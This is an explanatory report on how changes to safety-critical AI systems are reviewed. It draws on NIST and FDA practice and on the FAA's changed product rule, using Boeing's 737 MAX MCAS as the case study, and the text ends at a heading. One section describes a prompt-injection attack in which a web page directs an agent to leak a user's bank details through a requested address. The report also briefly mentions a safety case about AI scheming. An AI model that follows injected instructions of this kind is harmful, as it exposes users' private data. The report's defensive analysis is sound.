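# How additions to safety-critical AI systems are reviewed and approved

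## What a change-approval procedure asks for

Change approval, also called change control, is the review that an existing system must pass before its owner alters it. Aircraft makers, medical device makers and operators of large computer systems work under such reviews because a later addition can make unsafe a system that was safe when first approved. The same is true of AI systems whose failure could cause serious harm, such as a program that reads medical scans or an agent (an AI system that takes actions through software tools) with access to a company's servers. Developers keep adding to these systems, for example by giving them a web browser, a memory of past conversations or a newer model. Someone has to decide whether to allow each addition and on what evidence, and plan for the possibility that the decision is wrong.

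### Components and changes

A component is any separable part of an AI system: the model, a tool it can use, a memory, a data source, a safeguard such as an output filter, or the system prompt. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which a language model receives before the user's messages. A change is anything that makes the system differ from its baseline, the last approved version.

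The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the security rules for federal computer systems. Its draft *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026) adapts those rules to AI that makes predictions. The draft adds data and pipeline configurations and the model's own configuration files to the usual hardware and software in the baseline, because predictive AI may bring in elements, such as machine learning libraries and model architectures, that the baselines of ordinary office systems do not explicitly cover. According to the draft's advice on studying the effects of a change, minor configuration changes could significantly alter how a model behaves.

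A change need not touch any program code. A developer can run the same training program on new data and get a model that answers differently. An administrator can tick a box that lets an assistant send email from a mailbox it could previously only read. An operator can add an English sentence to a system prompt. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for company AI systems, treats every prompt edit as a code change that needs its own evaluation run before release. It also recommends retesting every prompt after a model swap, even if the prompts haven't changed, because different models respond differently to the same instructions. A team that wants to change both should test the new model with the old prompts first. Otherwise, if something breaks, it will be hard to tell which change caused it.

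Some changes happen without the owner doing anything. Many applications run on a model that another company maintains. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this company may update the model without notice, so the application's owner cannot freeze the version that passed review. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, also counts new users, new tasks and newly discovered hazards as changes. For example, a warehouse robot that starts work in a hospital is physically the same, but nobody has checked it around patients.

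### From request to rollback

Suppose a company has an email assistant that summarises incoming messages, and a team wants to give it a memory of past correspondence.

The team first files a request that describes and justifies the change. NIST's *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2011) also allows ordinary users to file one.

The next step is screening, which decides whether the change is large enough to need full approval. NIST's guide lets an organisation keep a list of preapproved changes, such as security patches from a vendor, and a list of changes wholly exempt from control, such as new user accounts. Staff still test and document the preapproved changes. Such lists work when small edits have small effects, which one can't assume with AI. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) instead sorts changes by what they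 can affect. Under its scheme, even a change to report formatting requires proof that every path to a decision still runs identical code on identical inputs. A model swap or prompt edit requires nothing new, provided that the permitted paths of analysis stay the same and the developer has already validated a rule covering all of them. This probably doesn't contradict the advice in *AI Assurance* to retest everything after a model swap, because fixed paths limit what a new model can do, and a typical email assistant has no such limits.

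The memory clearly needs full review, so the team carries out an impact analysis, which identifies the other parts of the system and the earlier safety assumptions that the change affects. For example, the team checks whether the output filter can recognize private data from the memory, and whether the first approval relied on the assistant forgetting everything between sessions. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* places this analysis before implementation and describes doing it in a separate test environment, so that a faulty change cannot reach the live system. The result determines how much evidence the team must gather. In *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a minor change may call for targeted regression tests, which check that what used to work still works, while a change to a robot's physical authority or its exposure to hazards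 may call for a new evaluation of the whole system.

Much of the evidence consists of comparisons with the baseline. A non-inferiority test, for instance, checks statistically that the new version is not worse than a comparator by more than a fixed margin. Lee and colleagues note that developers often compare AI systems with human or automated systems that nobody ever formally certified. Showing that a new version is no worse than such a system gives little assurance of safety if nobody established that the system was safe.

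The most complete form of evidence is a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer writes the case, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a company board or a regulator acts on it. The decision-maker presumes the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise by the argument.

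A safety case holds only within its stated scope, and changes can take a system outside that scope. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of improvements in prompting and surrounding software, plus further training on the order of a tenth of the original computation. Beyond these limits, the developer must write a new case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme (to pursue hidden aims against its developer). The review recommends that the case state which observed behaviour would invalidate it, because the developer is actively working to build many of the capabilities that could undermine the case.

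In NIST's scheme, a configuration control board typically reviews the test plan and results, then decides whether to approve the change. A named senior official explicitly accepts the risk for the system as a whole. Urgent repairs follow a faster route. If someone makes a change outside the process, the organisation analyses and tests it afterwards.

After approval, the company can stage the release, giving the memory to a small group first and expanding access depending on the results. Monitoring continues for both harm and unapproved departures from the baseline. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes users who cannot understand why the same input now gives a different output. A doctor who has learned when to trust the old version may trust the new one in the same way, even where it is less reliable. Announcing every update would overwhelm users, so the paper proposes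 announcing only changes that cross a threshold of relevance for a given kind of user.

If the change proves harmful, the company rolls back to the last approved version. NIST's controls call for organisations to keep earlier baselines for this purpose, including the configuration files and documentation. Rollback restores the software but does not undo most of its effects, such as an email the assistant has already sent. It may also be impossible if an outside vendor has withdrawn the old model.

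### Whether the addition is needed and whether it is safe

A reviewer can ask separately for evidence that the memory is needed and evidence that it is safe. It is needed if the company cannot reach a worthwhile goal as well without it or with a less risky component. It is safe if the whole system, with the memory added, keeps risk within the accepted limit.

Whether an addition is safe and whether it is needed are separate questions. A tool that reports the phases of the moon would pass almost any safety test, but an accounts department has no use for it. Letting an AI system pay invoices without a human signature might be the only way to clear a backlog overnight, but it could expose the company to losses it will not accept.

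Reviewers ask whether a component is needed, even when it seems safe, mainly because safety evidence is never complete. Tests cover only a sample of situations, so an unneeded component can add risks the tests missed without bringing any benefit. The argument against asking is that users tend to know better than a reviewer what is useful to them, and that the uses of a new tool often become clear only once people have it. Security practice applies a narrower test, the principle of least privilege. NIST's draft has organisations grant people, services and models only the minimum access they require for their assigned functions. This test takes those functions as given and checks only whether the access exceeds what they require.

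The word "accepted" can again blur the questions of need and safety. Under the fixed limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a system fails if its chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more per year, however useful the system is. A reviewer who instead weighs risk against benefit can't judge safety without also considering need.

### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

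Adding a tool that reads web pages to a system whose memory holds a user's private data exposes that data to prompt injection, in which an outsider places text in material the AI system reads and the system follows that text as instructions. For example, a web page could contain instructions to look up the user's bank details and include them in the address of the next page the assistant requests. The outsider's server would then record that address. This leak requires both components, because the tool alone has no private data to reveal and outsiders' text doesn't reach the memory without the tool.

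Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) identifies three properties that together make such an attack possible: the agent processes untrustworthy input, has access to private data or sensitive systems, and can change things or communicate with the outside. Under the rule, an agent may have any two within one session, but an agent with all three needs human approval or some other reliable check. In Meta's example, an email assistant opens a spam message containing instructions to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them. The attack fails if the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders, has no private data, or cannot send to a stranger until a person has checked the draft. In the web example above, the browsing tool alone supplies two of the properties, since requesting a web address is also a way of sending data. Meta therefore suggests barring a travel assistant from visiting addresses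 it has constructed itself.

This is why testing a new component by itself proves so little. A system with $n$ components contains

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, which is 45 for ten components and 55 for eleven, so the eleventh creates ten new pairs. Pairs aren't the end of it either, because the spam attack needs three properties and a different component may supply each. Ten components form 120 groups of three and eleven form 165. A reviewer who tests only the new component has therefore looked at one item out of 56 (the component, ten pairs and 45 groups of three), without counting anything larger.

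Most of those combinations are surely harmless, and a good impact analysis finds the few that aren't. Meta's rule lets the reviewer establish three facts about the whole system instead of going through the list of pairs. But the rule addresses only the worst consequences of prompt injection. Meta says it doesn't cover agent mistakes or excessive privileges, among other things, and warns that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

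### The two errors

A review can go wrong by approving a harmful change or by refusing a good one. With the same evidence, a reviewer reduces one error by accepting more of the other. Suppose 20 of 200 proposed changes are harmful. A review that stops 90% of the harmful changes and 5% of the good ones lets through 2 harmful changes and refuses 9 good ones. A stricter review that stops 95% of the harmful changes and 20% of the good ones lets through 1 harmful change and refuses 36 good ones. The stricter review prevents one more harmful change but refuses 27 more good ones, which is worthwhile if the harm is a plane crash but not if it is a misfiled email. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but gathering it takes time and staff.

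Approving a harmful change is also a more visible error than refusing an improvement, because the harmful change has victims and may lead to an inquiry, while the refusal usually leaves no trace. Refusing a change is often less safe than this makes it look. Ferrario and Hatherley reject a halt to all updates because a system that isn't updated becomes less suited to its setting as the world changes. Even adding a safeguard can do harm. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, a check that can only veto findings can be added without new evidence, which makes sense when the concern is false findings. In a program that looks for tumours, a similar check could suppress true findings.

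### Three designs of review

Per-change approval requires a reviewer to examine every significant change before release. This suits unforeseen additions, such as a browser for a system that never had one. However, the process is slow and delays good changes as well as bad ones.

Under a pre-approved change plan, the reviewer approves a list of future changes in advance, along with the tests each must pass. The developer can then make any listed change that passes its tests without asking again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls its version a predetermined change control plan. This approach suits regular retraining on fresh data of the same kind. It works only if the tests, which are written before anyone has seen the change, would catch what could go wrong with it.

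With release and monitoring, the owner releases the change without prior approval and relies on detecting problems and rolling the change back. Users get improvements soonest, but they bear the risk of whatever the developer's own tests missed. The design is reasonable for harm that shows quickly and that rollback can undo, such as a badly worded summary. Rollback can't undo a leaked inbox, so the email assistant's memory should be reviewed before release.

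## Aviation: the changed product rule and the MCAS function on the Boeing 737 MAX

In the United States, an airliner design needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which confirms that the design meets airworthiness standards. A manufacturer that later changes the design needs approval for the change too, under regulations the industry calls the changed product rule. The rule is a detailed form of per-change approval, and it was in force when Boeing gave its 737 MAX a flight-control function that played a part in two crashes.

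### Why changed aircraft have their own rule

Until the early 1940s, a manufacturer that put a different engine into an aircraft had to apply for a new type certificate. According to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000), this was not a great burden because the standards changed little from year to year. Then technology and standards began to change quickly, and an aircraft only a few years old might have to meet very different requirements. The FAA's predecessor responded by requiring a new certificate only for quite extensive changes.

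Manufacturers could then keep a design going for decades. By 2000, some airplanes in production had evolved from models certified 25 years earlier. Each version differed little from the one before, but the latest could differ a great deal from the first without having met all the standards written in between. The FAA didn't consider these airplanes unsafe, since in practice they had features that served the purpose of most of the newer standards. But it wanted new and changed products alike to be as safe as practicable, so it rewrote the rule in 2000.

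### The rule step by step

eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* (section 21.19 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, or CFR) sets the first test. A manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate if a change is what the FAA calls "substantial", meaning so extensive that the FAA would have to recheck almost the whole aircraft.

Smaller changes come under section 21.101, eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*. By default, the change and the areas it affects must meet the standards in force on the day the manufacturer applies. If a manufacturer applies in 2026 to lengthen a 1980s airliner, the longer fuselage and anything the extra length affects, such as cabin evacuation arrangements, must meet the 2026 standards. An application to change an airliner lasts five years. A manufacturer that takes longer must pick a later date for determining which standards apply,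 which can bring in newer ones.

The rule then lists the situations in which a manufacturer may use older standards, though never older than those in the existing certificate. The most important is when the change is not "significant". A change is automatically significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or its principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), an advisory circular on applying the rule, gives examples of assumptions that no longer hold: pressurizing a fuselage that had no pressurization, or operating a land plane from water. Significance is judged for the aircraft as a whole, so a change to one system usually isn't significant, but a switch to fly-by-wire controls (electronic signals instead of cables) might be.

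Under this test, the FAA counts small changes together. In one of the circular's examples, a manufacturer proposes a 5% weight increase after earlier increases of 4% and 3%, neither of which triggered newer standards. The FAA judges the proposal as an increase of about 12%.

The FAA also assesses changes as a group if they serve the same purpose. For example, an airline that wants more seats may need a longer fuselage, which adds weight and may require more thrust, so the FAA assesses all of these changes together. If the manufacturer modernizes the cockpit displays at the same time, the FAA assesses those separately. The procedure uses a change's purpose mainly for this grouping. The manufacturer must provide evidence that the change is safe. It also states why it wants the change, but the FAA doesn't have to decide whether that reason is good enough, so the rule requires no evidence of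 need.

When the FAA classes a change as not significant, it still checks whether the old standards are adequate for that change. If the design contains a novel feature that no existing standard covers, the FAA writes special conditions for it. For example, if a manufacturer adds an electronic display of flight-critical air data to an airplane whose old standards don't cover lightning, the FAA will require lightning protection even though the change is not significant.

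The remaining exceptions apply to parts of an aircraft that has undergone a significant change. Areas that the change doesn't affect can keep their old standards. An impact analysis identifies these areas, and it must consider more than the parts that mechanics will touch. Winglets, the upturned tips on many wings, put more load on the structure inside the wing, so that structure counts as affected even if it is strong enough to need no alteration. Similarly, adding a fuel tank can affect an airplane's existing tanks by changing how fuel moves between them.

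Until 2012, the text of the rule required the "changed product" to comply. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012) revised the wording to require compliance only from the change and the areas it affects. A follow-up notice of the same title (2013) described the new wording as a correction that matched the agency's intent and its practice before and after 2000. That may well be true, but the formal duty now covers only areas that somebody has identified as affected.

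A manufacturer can also keep an older standard for an affected area if the newer one "would not contribute materially to the level of safety". The usual evidence is a good service record with the existing design. The FAA sees little sense in altering a well-understood part that has worked acceptably for years, unless the new standard exists because of a flaw in that design. Finally, the manufacturer can argue that compliance would be impractical, meaning that it would cost too much for the safety it adds. The manufacturer proposes the classification and the exceptions, and the FAA makes the final decision on both.

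### An example of the cost test

One example in the circular is the conversion of a passenger airliner into a freighter, where the standard at issue covers sudden loss of pressure. If a door opens in flight or a piece of an engine punctures the fuselage, air rushes out of one compartment, and the pressure difference can collapse a floor and damage the systems that run through it.

The original airplane could withstand a hole of 1.1 square feet. The latest standard would require it to survive one of 5.74 square feet. With the applicant's planned reinforcements, the freighter could withstand a hole of 3.65 square feet at the front and 2.65 square feet at the back. Meeting the latest standard would have required major modifications to the floor beams.

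The FAA then looks at the accident record, which shows four such events in 200 million departures of large jets, two of which killed more than a tenth of the people on board. The applicant expects to build more than 2,000 of these airplanes, each making two flights a day. The circular concludes only that there will statistically be accidents in future, but one can finish the sum. The fleet would make

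$$2{,}000 \times 2 \times 365 = 1.46 \text{ million}$$

departures a year. At one event per 50 million departures, that comes to about 0.03 events a year, or one every 34 years. The FAA accepted that full compliance would eliminate the hazard. It nevertheless let the applicant keep the original standard on hole size, because the reinforced design came close enough at an acceptable cost.

In another of the circular's examples the decision goes the other way. A manufacturer lengthens an airliner and gives it a new landing gear, which changes where debris from the wheels strikes the wing. It would like to keep its old fuel tank covers, although the newer standard calls for covers that resist impact and fire. The record shows two accidents in 200 million departures. With 2,000 airplanes making five flights a day, this gives one accident about every 27 years, which is close to the freighter's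 figure. The FAA also rates the new covers as slightly less effective against their hazard than the stronger floor would be against its own. But better covers cost very little, so the FAA requires them. (It also considers weak covers in the path of debris an unsafe feature, which would rule them out anyway.)

Two hazards of roughly equal size led to opposite decisions, mostly because of the price of removing them. That seems like a sensible way to spend money on safety, but the evidence is the weak point. Neither example gives a cost in dollars, and the freighter example includes no estimate of how many of the four past events involved a hole too large for the reinforced floor but small enough for a compliant one. Without that estimate, we can't tell whether the applicant's partial improvement would have removed most of the danger or little of it. According to the circular, a clear case needs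 no detailed cost analysis, and arguments for impracticality tend to succeed when the applicant and the FAA agree early on that the effort would be out of proportion. However, an applicant can't argue that its own company is small or short of money.

### What the review costs

Before adopting the rule in 2000, the FAA asked experienced certification staff to review a random sample of past applications and judge how the new rule would have affected each one. They could assess 227. About 49% would have counted as not significant, and nearly 10% would have qualified for one of the other exceptions. The remaining 41% would have had to meet newer standards. For most of these, the staff expected the cost of compliance to rise by less than 10%. They expected an increase of more than 25% for only 1.3% of the whole sample.

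The paperwork added about 17,000 hours a year across all applicants, at an average cost of $728 per application. The FAA projected 20-year costs of $53.1 million for paperwork and $128 million for compliance. The compliance figure is based on an assumed average project cost of $100,000, the price of fitting a helicopter with medical equipment, so it is of very little use for estimating the cost of recertifying part of an airliner.

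The Air Transport Association, which represented airlines, objected that the FAA hadn't shown that the rule's benefits exceeded its costs. It pointed out that the agency had previously justified some standards for new designs but failed to justify them for derivatives of old ones. The FAA answered that the costs could not exceed the benefits, because an applicant would get an exception if compliance would cost it too much. That argument holds only if the FAA judges each exception correctly, and the agency conceded that it could not accurately predict or quantify the benefits.

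Small companies had more success with their objections. They submitted about 62% of applications, and based on the sample, an estimated 48% of their projects would have to meet newer standards, compared with 29% for large companies. The final rule therefore applies the old standards to light aircraft unless the FAA justifies using newer ones.

The agency also rejected applying the newest standards to every change without exception and requiring complete recertification every ten years, both of which would have been stricter. It left unaffected areas out of the rule to limit costs and to protect safety, because redesigning a part that works can introduce new faults.

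### How Boeing added MCAS

The 737 entered service in the 1960s, and Boeing certified the MAX as another amendment to the original type certificate. The new version had larger engines, mounted further forward and higher. When the nose is already high, the housings of these engines generate lift, so the pilot needs less force on the control column to raise the nose further. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) states that the purpose of MCAS was to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

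Consistent handling was also worth a lot of money. If the MAX flew like its predecessor, airlines could move their pilots to it without simulator training. In its September 2020 investigation report, the US House transportation committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per airplane if such training proved necessary.

MCAS was originally a modest addition. It worked only in unusual high-speed maneuvers, required both a high g-force and a steep angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that handling at low speed also needed correction, so it extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

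That left the angle of attack as the main trigger. The airplane had two sensors for it, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. If that sensor failed and gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down. If the pilot corrected this and the false reading continued, MCAS would push the nose down again a few seconds later. After the crashes, the FAA (2021) reviewed the airplane and listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

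Boeing rated a mistaken activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure. Under FAA guidance, a major failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, whereas a "catastrophic" one must be rarer than once in a billion hours and must never result from a single fault. Boeing chose the milder rating because it assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, without reproducing the sensor failure that would cause the movement. A real sensor failure also sets off other alarms, so the test pilots had an easier task than airline crews would. The House committee found in Boeing's records that a test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had described the result as catastrophic.

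### What the FAA and the pilots knew

The FAA approved the MAX in 2017. After the crashes, it commissioned a review by a panel from ten aviation authorities and NASA, which reported in October 2019. The panel found that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about MCAS, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). The panel's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes safety documents that Boeing did not consistently update as MCAS grew. Some FAA staff knew about parts of MCAS, but different pieces of the information went to groups that weren't in contact with one another.

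The FAA was also at fault. The panel concluded that the agency could not have properly assessed Boeing's proposed certification work on MCAS, because it knew too little about what the function did and had "limited involvement" in oversight (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). The agency had assigned too few specialists to the project, according to Insurance Journal (2019), and Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorized to approve design changes on its behalf did much of the checking. The panel found evidence that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of them.

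Most MAX pilots first heard of MCAS after the first crash. In March 2016, a Boeing technical pilot had asked the FAA to approve leaving it out of the flight manual. The FAA group responsible for pilot training, which still believed that MCAS operated only in rare high-speed conditions, agreed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group, although a jury later acquitted the one who stood trial.

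### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed about twelve minutes after taking off from Jakarta on October 29, 2018. Indonesian investigators found that a replacement sensor, wrongly calibrated in an earlier repair, was reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times. The captain countered it each time until he handed control to the first officer, who did not counter it enough.

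The FAA then told airlines to respond to such a failure by switching off the electric motor that drives the stabilizer. It left the airplane in service while Boeing prepared new software. This was a release-and-monitor approach, even though rolling back a change cannot undo a crash. An internal FAA analysis from December 2018, which the House committee later made public, estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

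Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff on March 10, 2019, again following a false reading from one sensor. Its crew switched off the motor that moves the stabilizer, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move it by hand. The two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX that month, and the FAA kept it on the ground until November 2020.

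### Which step failed

MCAS probably deserved a light review when it could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees in rare maneuvers. The failure came in the impact analysis after Boeing enlarged the function. Somebody should then have checked whether the hazard rating, the use of a single sensor and the assumption about pilots still held. Under the circular, changes that occur during a certification program may require the FAA to reconsider which standards apply.

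There are two explanations for why nobody did so effectively. One is that the reviewers lacked the information, and the other is that the rule allowed an old design to go without a proper review.

The case for the first is strong, because the existing rule already included a step that could have caught MCAS. A novel feature triggers special conditions or at least an issue paper, a document in which the FAA and the manufacturer agree on how to handle an unusual question. Boeing was using the stabilizer in a new way, to change how the control column felt to the pilot. The Joint Authorities Technical Review judged that FAA staff would likely have required an issue paper if they had fully understood this, and that the paper would likely have exposed the danger that the stabilizer could overpower the pilot's controls.

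Even if the FAA had treated the MAX as a completely new aircraft under the latest standards, Boeing would still have supplied the hazard rating. If it had again rated a false activation as "major", on the same assumption about pilots, a single sensor could have passed. With an accurate rating, even the existing rule would have prohibited the single sensor.

There is also evidence for the second explanation. The Indonesian investigators concluded that the reliance on one sensor had met all certification requirements, given the mistaken assumptions about pilots. The House committee took two crashes of a compliant airplane as proof that the regulations needed repair. According to Roll Call, the panel also found that the FAA's requirements had not kept pace with increasingly complex aircraft. It wanted regulators to evaluate every change from the perspective of the whole aircraft, a broader task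 than checking a list of affected areas.

Newer standards require a cockpit alerting system that helps pilots sort out several warnings at once. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that Boeing had obtained an exception from parts of these standards for the MAX, after estimating the cost of full compliance at more than $10 billion. The crews in both crashes faced a confusing mix of alarms. A modern alerting system might have helped them understand what was happening, though it would not have stopped MCAS.

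The missing information seems to have been the more direct cause, but the rule gave Boeing a reason to supply less information. The House committee quotes minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting where staff warned that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and more pilot training. They proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Any review that requires more work for new features gives applicants a reason to understate what is new, and a regulator that relies on the applicant's description will have trouble noticing.

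### Whether the airplane needed MCAS

Regulators took up this question only after the crashes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA examine how the MAX behaves near a stall without MCAS. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) flew the airplane with MCAS off and announced in January 2021 that it was stable and had no tendency to pitch up. This contradicts a common belief that the MAX can't fly safely without MCAS.

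Neither agency made Boeing remove MCAS, however. The standards also govern how control forces build up as the nose rises, and Boeing had added MCAS to correct the airplane's handling. The redesigned version compares both sensors and shuts itself off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises steeply, and it can't move the stabilizer farther than the pilot can counter with the column. The airplane therefore needed some way to correct its handling, but not one that depended on a single sensor and could repeat its command indefinitely. If reviewers had asked early on for evidence that MCAS was needed, they might have noticed this difference, because they would have had to ask whether something less risky could do the same job.

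### The reforms

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to disclose to the FAA any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. According to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), Section 117, on the changed product rule, required the agency to consider whether to set an age after which a type certificate could no longer be amended, and whether some changes, such as a new flight control system, should always require a new certificate. The agency also had to review whether its practices ensured that it evaluated changes at the level of the whole aircraft.

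The FAA took these questions to a working group with the aviation authorities of Europe, Canada, Brazil, China and Japan. In a separate study, MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, weighed the costs and benefits of the age limit and advised against it. MITRE suggested that regulators instead identify the standards most critical to safety and give applicants less room to negotiate over them. The working group agreed with MITRE.

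The group's own September 2022 proposals dealt with gradual change more directly. Authorities would judge whether a change is substantial by comparing the aircraft with the originally certified design. A manufacturer could move this reference point forward only by showing that the whole aircraft met all current standards with no exceptions. The group also wanted an advisory board to keep classifications consistent. Most members favored abolishing the exception for impracticality, but a few were concerned about the limits of their own legal systems, and the group asked for public comment instead of recommending abolition.

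In April 2024 the FAA set up a rulemaking committee made up largely of manufacturers and companies that modify aircraft. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024) contains 14 recommendations, most of which came from these industry members. The committee accepted the fixed reference point and proposed a multi-factor method for deciding when a change is substantial. It also proposed that manufacturers repeat their search for affected areas as a design develops, with specific attention to the cockpit, human factors and safety-critical information. If Boeing had repeated its analysis this way in 2016, it would have had to re-examine how pilots would cope with the enlarged MCAS.

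The industry side sought protection from the cost of the stricter test but did not oppose the test outright. The committee asked for relief for products already approved or in development. It also wanted to let some aircraft continue under their old certificates after crossing the threshold for a substantial change, if the manufacturer could justify it. Both requests would spare companies the expense of recertifying an entire aircraft, but they would weaken the fixed reference point if the FAA granted them freely.

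After the FAA asked for clearer definitions, the FAA *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), issued in July, made 27 further recommendations. Foreign authorities had criticized one of the committee's earlier definitions as complex and imprecise, and warned that it could reduce the number of changes classed as significant. The definition appeared to count a change at the level of the whole aircraft only if it affected both the aircraft's operation and its design. The committee said it had not intended this and simplified the text. It kept the exception for impracticality but revised its definition, and proposed that the FAA work out how the public could comment on such exceptions.

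The latest available versions of the two central regulations include none of the committee's recommendations. Section 21.101, as of August 17, 2026, was last amended in February 2024, ten months before the committee first reported. Section 21.19, which determines when an aircraft needs a new certificate, still had its wording from 2000 in late May 2026. The addendum still presents its proposed guidance as revisions to the 2016 circular. Manufacturers that apply to change an airliner therefore face essentially the same test for significance, and the same exceptions, as Boeing did with the MAX.

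## Medical software: changes the FDA approves in advance

A program that reads medical scans changes much more often than an airliner because its maker can retrain it whenever enough new scans come in. If every retrained version had to wait for a regulator, doctors could spend months using a version the maker already knew how to improve. The FDA, which regulates such programs as medical devices, lets makers avoid the wait with a predetermined change control plan, its version of the pre-approved change plan.

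### When a change needs a new submission

A new device can reach the US market by several routes. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective. Many others go through the 510(k) process, where the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. If no comparable device exists and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request, which creates a new category of device if the FDA grants it.

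The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) is its guidance on approving changes in advance. By default, the maker of a 510(k) device must file again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. The rule is stricter for devices with premarket approval, which generally need a new filing for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. Improvements count too, since a program that finds many more tumours than before is significantly more effective.

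The maker uses a series of questions in the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes to decide whether a change needs a new 510(k) submission. A change made only to strengthen security, or only to bring the software back to its cleared specification, normally doesn't. For any other change, the maker asks whether it creates or alters a risk of significant harm that the existing safeguards don't control, whether it calls for a new or altered safeguard against such harm, and whether it could significantly affect the clinical performance on which the intended use depends. If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the change usually needs a new 510(k). For a tumour detector retrained to find more tumours, the answer to the last question would almost certainly be yes.

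If every answer is no, the maker can make the change without asking the FDA first. It still has to test, approve and document the change under its quality system, the internal procedures that the FDA requires of device makers. The maker decides on its own how to classify the change, and the FDA may not see the reasoning unless it inspects the company. In aviation, the manufacturer proposes a classification and the FAA decides.

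### How a plan replaces later submissions

The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans for AI devices in a 2019 discussion paper. Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the federal device law. Under this section, a maker needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The section covers all kinds of devices, including those without software. A competitor claiming equivalence must compare its device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan, which prevents unreviewed changes from becoming the standard for other products.

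The FDA reissued its guidance for AI devices in August 2025, apparently with few changes of substance. The summary of its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the same contents for a plan and the same routes to market as the December 2024 version. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) highlighted provisions on monitoring after release, rollback and public descriptions of the plan, which were all in the 2024 text. According to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025), the 2024 text differed little from a 2023 draft, and the most noteworthy change was a title that covered all AI instead of only machine learning. The guidance isn't binding, and FDA officials stressed in a webinar for industry, *Final Guidance* (2025), that makers don't have to use a plan.

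The 2024 text divides a plan into three parts. One part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it, and the performance the changed device should reach. It also states how often updates will come, whether people or software will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes. It will consider devices that update themselves, but suggests that makers limit what the automatic updates can do.

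The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. Developers must not have access to the test data while they build the new version, and those data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The maker sets the passing score in advance. It compares the new version with both the original device and the most recent version, which offers some protection against a gradual loss of quality over repeated updates. If the new version fails, the maker doesn't release it and records the failure. The maker may run the test again if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, but it judges for itself whether the cause is unrelated.

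The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then covers how the changes affect one another and what happens if the maker makes all of them. A plan with three changes permits seven modified devices: three with one change, three with two and one with all three. The number is manageable mainly because the plan is short. The assessment must also cover the device's other software and its hardware, since a better model can still cause problems in the machine it controls.

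The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and can authorize the device alone if it can't resolve its objections to the plan. Once the FDA authorizes a plan, the maker decides whether a given change falls within it. Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" under federal law, and the FDA can have it seized. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission.

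When the maker later files for some other change, the FDA asks it to summarize the changes it has already made under the plan. The agency does not intend to judge again whether those changes were adequate, so the maker's own tests may be the last check on them unless something goes wrong in use.

### Which changes fit

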